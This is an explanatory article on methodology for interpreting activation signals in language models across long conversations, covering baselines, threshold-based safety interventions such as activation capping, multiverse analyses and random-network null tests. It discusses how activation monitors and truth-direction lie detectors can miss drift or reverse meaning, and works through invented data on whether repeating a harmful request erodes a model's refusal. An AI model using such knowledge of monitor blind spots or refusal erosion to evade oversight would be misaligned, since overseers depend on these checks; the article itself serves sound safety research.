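| Neutral conversation of equal length (9, 7.5, 6) | −3 | −2 | −1 | low at first, then recovering |

The first three baselines are constants, so only the neutral conversation changes the slope of the trace. Here the signal fell by 3 in the neutral conversation and by 1 in the emotional one. Subtracting the neutral conversation therefore makes a decline look like a recovery, and a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute a rise of 2 to the emotional content.

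Using turn 0 as the baseline makes it possible to measure the effect of the opening message, but it requires a comparable measurement before the conversation starts. Lampinen and colleagues got one by asking the same questions at turn 0 and later. Luo and Laban (2026) did something similar with behaviour in *SPASM*, asking a simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again later. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the two answers. Any rewording counts as drift on this measure, even if the persona hasn't changed. Asking the questions again after a neutral conversation would show how much drift to expect from rewording alone.

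The first turn is a convenient baseline because every conversation has one, and subtracting it removes lasting differences between conversations. It also removes any effect the system prompt and first message have already had. The emotional conversations that started low on Lu and colleagues' principal component would look normal against this baseline.

An extraction average is the same for every conversation, so it preserves differences between them. But it depends on the characters, questions and token positions the researchers chose, and it usually comes from short exchanges. It can't show what a long but ordinary conversation looks like.

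Comparing against a neutral conversation of equal length removes the effects of length, if researchers match it by tokens as well as turns. But the neutral conversation may itself drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had copies of a model discuss a topic as neutral participants for 20 turns, and their messages moved from a shared starting region towards regions typical of each model. That paper tracked the meaning of the text, not internal activations, but activations may well drift too. Researchers should therefore plot neutral conversations next to the test conversation before subtracting them.

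### What a fixed threshold inherits

Some safety systems act when a projection crosses a threshold. Lu and colleagues used one in a method they call activation capping:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the assistant axis scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2 along the axis. It leaves projections above 5 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their extraction data. In two models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

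This threshold depends on the extraction data. Adding more theatrical characters to the data could move the 25th percentile, and therefore the point at which the system acts, even though the model hasn't changed. The same percentile also doesn't suit every direction. When Lu and colleagues capped the principal component in Qwen 3 32B instead, the 1st percentile seemed to work better than the 25th. Their main test used short exchanges. They tried the cap on some longer conversations as case studies, but these aren't enough to estimate how often it would act in ordinary long conversations.

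In the made-up conversations, the choice of baseline determines which one sets off an alarm.

| Alarm rule | Emotional conversation | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection below 5.5 | from turn 9 | from turn 18, if the trend continues |
| More than 2 below its own first turn | never in 15 turns | from turn 11 |
| More than 2 below the neutral conversation at the same turn | turns 1 to 7 | does not apply |

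An alarm set at 5.5 is the same whether its designers describe the threshold as 2.5 below turn 0 or 1.5 above the extraction average. It goes off in any conversation where the signal drifts down for long enough, including a harmless one about code. The alarm based on the first turn misses the emotional conversation and flags the neutral one. The third alarm, which uses a neutral conversation for comparison, stops at turn 8 because the signal has fallen there too. If that general decline is itself dangerous, this comparison hides it.

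A threshold also works only if the direction keeps its meaning. In the chakra conversation, a lie detector built on Lampinen and colleagues' direction would have rated false claims as more truthful than true ones. The margin reveals such a reversal, but calculating it requires both true and false answers. A monitor for a live conversation usually has only one statement and no answer key. It could regularly insert questions with known answers into a copy of the conversation, although generic questions would have missed this reversal.

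A large movement also isn't always dangerous. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the projection after a first turn of role-play correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between movement and behaviour. When activations were pushed along a direction meant to detect unsafe behaviour, pushing in late layers moved the projection furthest but barely changed what the models did. Developers should therefore choose a threshold by checking it against behaviour in conversations of the length they expect, and check it again whenever they change the model, the layer or the system prompt.

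## Repeating one analysis under many baselines and against random networks

A researcher can run the analysis with every reasonable baseline and compare the results. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every workable combination on the same data and report all the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, describes a hypothetical study with three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses, and if the study reports only one, readers don't know what the other 35 would have shown.

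### One dataset, 168 teams

A related approach is to give the same data to many teams. Trübutschek, Yang and colleagues, in *EEGManyPipelines*, describe a project in which 396 researchers in 168 teams analysed the same EEG recordings from 33 people, who viewed a stream of photographs and judged whether each was new or repeated. Earlier studies of similar tasks had found modest effects, so the choice of analysis could plausibly change the result. Each team worked as it normally would, whereas a multiverse analysis can include combinations of analysis choices that nobody would use in practice.

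No two teams processed the data identically. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *EEGManyPipelines*, the final report to the project's funder, teams agreed on average 76.9% of the time on whether the data confirmed a hypothesis about ERPs. The organisers call this a high consensus, but the figure needs a baseline. If it is the share of teams on the majority side of a yes/no question, the lowest possible value is 50%. It would also mean that, on average, nearly one team in four drew the opposite conclusion from the same recordings.

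In *EEGManyPipelines*, Cesnaite and Busch link three steps to whether an effect was significant: the length of the baseline window, averaging across the time window, and the approach to multiple comparisons. The reference, the high-pass cut-off and the artifact-removal software affected the size of the effects instead. ANT Neuro's summary of a talk about the project, *Assessing the impact of analytical choices on EEG results*, lists only the baseline window and multiple comparisons as strongly associated with significance.

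The window length could matter for two reasons. A longer window averages out more noise, so subtracting the baseline adds less noise to the result. If successive samples were independent, doubling the window would halve the variance of the baseline. But a longer window also reaches further back, so it may include part of the response to the previous picture.

The association doesn't prove that the window caused the difference. Teams chose all their own settings, and those that chose a long window may also have used the same software package or statistical test. According to the project's final report, the teams' choices explained only a limited amount of the variation in p-values for two of the three ERP hypotheses.

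A smaller study had similar results. In *Garden of forking paths in ERP research*, Šoškić, Styles and colleagues (2024) applied 14 pipelines, covering the range of methods in published N400 studies, to one dataset. Baseline duration affected at least some of the outcomes, as did the high-pass cut-off, the reference and several other choices. Low-pass filtering was the only step that made no notable difference.

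### The same recordings processed 2,592 ways

One team can separate the effects of individual steps by varying them systematically. In *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, Kessler, Enge and Skeide took seven experiments with 40 participants and processed the data from each experiment in 2,592 ways. They trained two types of classifier to distinguish each experiment's two conditions, such as faces and cars. One type, EEGNet, is a small neural network that uses the whole trial. The other is a set of many simple classifiers, one for each moment in the trial.

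With the simple classifiers, they could also check for decoding in the baseline period. Decoding there is usually a false positive, because the brain can't respond to a picture that hasn't appeared yet.

| Step | Effect on decoding | False decoding in the baseline period |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a baseline | better in most experiments | less likely |
| Removing a straight-line trend from each trial | better, especially with the simple classifiers | more likely in most experiments |
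| High-pass filter at 0.5 Hz | better with both types | more likely in some experiments |
| Removing eye, muscle and other artifacts | worse with both types | less likely in most experiments |

Like strong filtering, detrending can improve the scores while making false early decoding more likely. Kessler and colleagues recommend also decoding the baseline period and plotting the result, because otherwise this problem can go unnoticed.

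High-pass filtering, detrending and baseline correction can partly substitute for one another, since each brings the trials to a similar level. Detrending mattered most without baseline correction, and it made the choice of high-pass filter less important. The simple classifiers did worst when all three steps were left out, but EEGNet performed well above average on unprocessed data. The benefit of baseline correction therefore depends on the other settings and the classifier, which a study that varies only the baseline can't show.

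Higher decoding accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a truer measure of brain activity. In one experiment, people searched for a target on the left or right of a screen, and a classifier had to identify the side from their EEG. Removing eye movements from the recordings made EEGNet much less accurate, presumably because people had glanced at the target and the classifier had used the electrical signal from their eyes. Removing muscle activity had a similar effect when the task was to tell left-hand from right-hand button presses. These signals might be useful in a device that people control with EEG, but a researcher studying how the brain directs attention would be measuring eye movements instead. Some of the lost information may still have come from the brain, because these corrections can remove brain activity too.

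Counting significant results has the same weakness. Kessler and colleagues discuss a study by Delorme, who compared pipelines by the number of electrodes that differed significantly between two conditions. A high-pass filter raised this number in all three datasets, while several other steps raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. But false effects created by the filter would also raise the count.

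### Which analyses belong in the multiverse

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which analyses the researcher includes. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) repeated a published study in 3,072 ways. In about a third of them, at least one of the original claims was reversed, for example from a rising trend to a falling one. In another third, at least one of the study's four statistical models failed to fit. The share of reversed results is high partly because an analysis counts as reversed if any one of four outcomes changes direction. Reversals were rare for two of those outcomes.

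Short and colleagues distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if a reviewer would accept it on its own. Two defensible analyses are equivalent if they also answer the same question equally well. For example, EEG researchers commonly use high-pass cut-offs of 0.1 Hz and 1 Hz, but the two aren't interchangeable for a slow response such as the P600. Likewise, a raw projection and one divided by the activation's length answer different questions. If their results disagree, the researcher has two findings to report, and the disagreement isn't evidence against either.

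Some common baselines should be left out of the list. When Kessler and colleagues studied the brain's response to pressing the wrong button, they took the baseline from before the picture appeared rather than just before the press, because brain activity may already differ between errors and correct answers by the time the person moves. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should include only analyses that fit a causal account someone is prepared to defend, and should report how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of account. The paper applies this rule to three well-known multiverse analyses. One result still looked fragile in the comparison examined, another was unstable because of analyses that the stated causal accounts ruled out, and the third no longer looked fragile.

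The share of analyses that agree depends on which analyses the researcher chose to run, so it is not a probability. For example, eight of ten analyses might compare a signal with turn 1 in slightly different ways and show a rise. The 80% figure then reflects how many versions of that comparison the researcher thought of, and all eight could share one false assumption, as in the theta studies.

Multiverse analyses are also becoming much easier to run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had AI systems fully analyze fixed datasets and another AI system check whether each analysis used sound methods. Changing the model or the persona in its instructions shifted the results, even among the analyses that passed the check. A researcher could therefore generate hundreds of respectable analyses and publish the most convenient ones. Listing the baselines before looking at any results, and reporting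 all of them, makes this kind of selection harder.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

Trying many baselines shows how far a result depends on the comparison, but every one of them could show an effect in a system that has none. A null model tests for this by applying the same analysis to such a system. In the best-known example, from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With 50,000 tests and a threshold of 0.001, for instance, chance alone would produce about 50 significant results.

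*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random numbers. Some of the network's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because a random network still carries information about its input. It gives each word its own vector, so a classifier can learn that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative.

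The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing:

1. Choose a number $T$ that measures the finding, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. Compute it for the trained network.
3. Build $B$ random networks of the same design and repeat the whole analysis on each, including any step that fits a classifier or finds a direction.
4. Count how many random networks give a result at least as large as the trained one.

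The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with }T\ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks. Adding 1 counts the trained network itself. If four of 99 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p=(1+4)/100=0.05$. If none does, $p=0.01$, the smallest value possible with 99 random networks. Without the added 1, $p$ would be zero in that case, which no finite number of random networks can justify.

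This limit matters when a researcher tests many layers. For 32 layers, the simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 32, to about 0.0016. A layer could pass that threshold only with at least 639 random networks, so 99 would be too few. Recording only the largest result across all layers in each network, and comparing those, requires fewer networks. The measure should also be independent of scale, as accuracy and correlation are, because random and trained networks can have activations of very different sizes.

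*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of information, with 100 random networks each.

| Information | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | all layers clearly better | no layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | better, with a peak in the middle layers | only the middle layers significantly better |
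| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia 160M | far better, even before the first layer | the final layers significantly better |

For film reviews, BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, but not enough to be significant. This doesn't show that BERT's training was useless, because the test measures how much training adds to what a classifier can already get from the words themselves.

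In the third experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A linear model could explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from these embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through random layers. Using zero as the baseline would credit the trained model's layers with geographic information that was mostly already in the embeddings.

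### Choosing what to randomise

Each way of randomising leaves something intact, and the test can only detect what the randomisation destroys.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a significant result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | design of the network and the text | training matters |
| All layers, but not the embeddings | what the model learned about single tokens | the trained layers add something |
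| One layer or block | the rest of the trained network | that block matters |
| The orientation of the activations at one layer | their lengths and the angles between them | the chosen direction is special |
| The labels | all activations | the activations are related to the labels |

Researchers can also use a partly trained checkpoint to see what later training added. Several of these tests take little compute even for large models, since they need no retraining and sometimes only one extra forward pass.

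The fourth row works only with a fixed direction. If $R$ is a random rotation, then

$$(Rh)\cdot u=h\cdot(R^{\top}u),$$

so rotating the activations $h$ and projecting them onto $u$ is the same as projecting the original activations onto a random direction. That is a useful comparison for a truth or persona direction. But if the researcher trains a new linear classifier after each rotation, it can simply find the rotated direction, and its accuracy will hardly change. The test would then give a large p-value however real the effect is.

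### A real signal with the wrong name

Comparing a signal against random networks can't show what the signal means. Suppose a researcher believes that a projection measures a model's confusion. The projection rises by 2 over a long conversation, and none of 99 random networks shows a comparable rise, so $p=0.01$. The rise probably depends on training, but the model may have learned to track how far it is into a text. If the projection also rises by 2 in an equally long, simple conversation about cake recipes, it may measure context length rather than confusion. Adding more random networks would lower the p-value but wouldn't help the researcher distinguish between these explanations.

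*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of error an estimand/claim mismatch, meaning that the researcher measured a different quantity from the one the claim is about. The claim about confusion needs both the random networks, which test whether the design alone could produce the rise, and the cake conversation, which tests whether length could.

A trend that appears in random networks may still be relevant. Information about a prompt fades in Xiang's untrained networks as well as in the trained ones, but a trained model could still depend on how much of that information remains.

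### A procedure for one trace

The following steps combine the two approaches for a single signal that changes over a conversation.

1. State the claim, including the comparison it implies and the result that would contradict it.
2. List the defensible baselines and write down what each one assumes. Group those that share an assumption.
3. Choose a control signal that the supposed cause should not affect but that general drift would.
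4. Run every baseline on the same data, for both the signal and the control. If the claim is that training or a particular direction matters, add the matching null model.
5. Report the sign and size of the result under each baseline, with its uncertainty, including the results that don't fit the claim.

Suppose someone claims that a user can weaken a chatbot's refusal by repeating a harmful request. The signal is a projection onto a direction that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. If the claim is true, the projection at turn 10 should be lower than it would have been without the repetition. The control signal is a projection onto a direction that separates British from American spelling, in conversations that use British spelling throughout. There is no obvious reason why repeating a harmful request would affect this second projection.

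The researcher records both signals just before the model answers, in 40 conversations of each kind. All the conversations are equally long. A value of 0 is the average for ordinary prompts, and the unit is one standard deviation across those prompts.

| Invented data | Turn 1 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, same harmful request ten times | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Refusal, same harmless request ten times | 0.2 | 0.1 |
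| Refusal, harmless chat with the harmful request only at turn 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Spelling, in all three kinds of conversation | 1.6 | 0.9 |

These data allow three comparisons. The researcher leaves out an empty-prompt baseline because it would only subtract a constant, and percentage changes because they don't suit projections.

| Baseline (invented results) | What it assumes | Refusal, with 95% interval | Spelling |
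|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 of the same conversation | Length alone doesn't change the projection | −0.9 (−1.1 to −0.7) | −0.7 |
| Change in the conversation with the repeated harmless request | Length lowers both projections by the same amount | −0.8 (−1.0 to −0.6) | 0 |
| Same harmful request after harmless chat | The content of the chat doesn't affect refusal | +0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 0 |

Two of the three baselines support the claim, with intervals that exclude zero, but deciding by majority vote would be a mistake. The first baseline fails the control check because spelling, the control signal, fell by 0.7 although the pressure should not have affected it, so something else lowers projections in long conversations.

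The second baseline passes that check but has a different problem. Refusal started at 2.0 for the harmful request and 0.2 for the harmless one, so if length shrinks projections by a proportion instead of a fixed amount, refusal of the harmful request falls by a much larger amount. The data fit this explanation, since refusal fell to 55% of its first value for the repeated harmful request and 50% for the harmless one, while spelling, the control signal, fell to 56%. Spelling couldn't reveal the problem because it started at the same level in every conversation.

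The third baseline doesn't require an assumption about starting levels, because it compares the same request at the same turn. It shows no sign that pressure lowers the projection, although the interval doesn't rule out a fall of up to 0.1. The researcher should report all three results and replace the original claim with a narrower one: at turn 10, the refusal projection for a harmful request is about half its value at turn 1, whether or not the user has asked before.

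The narrower claim may matter more for safety than the original, since it would apply to every long conversation. But it still assumes that the harmless chat is neutral. Friendly small talk might itself make the model less likely to refuse, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with a different filler, such as a long document to summarise. If the projection at turn 10 is again close to 1.0, length becomes the more likely cause.
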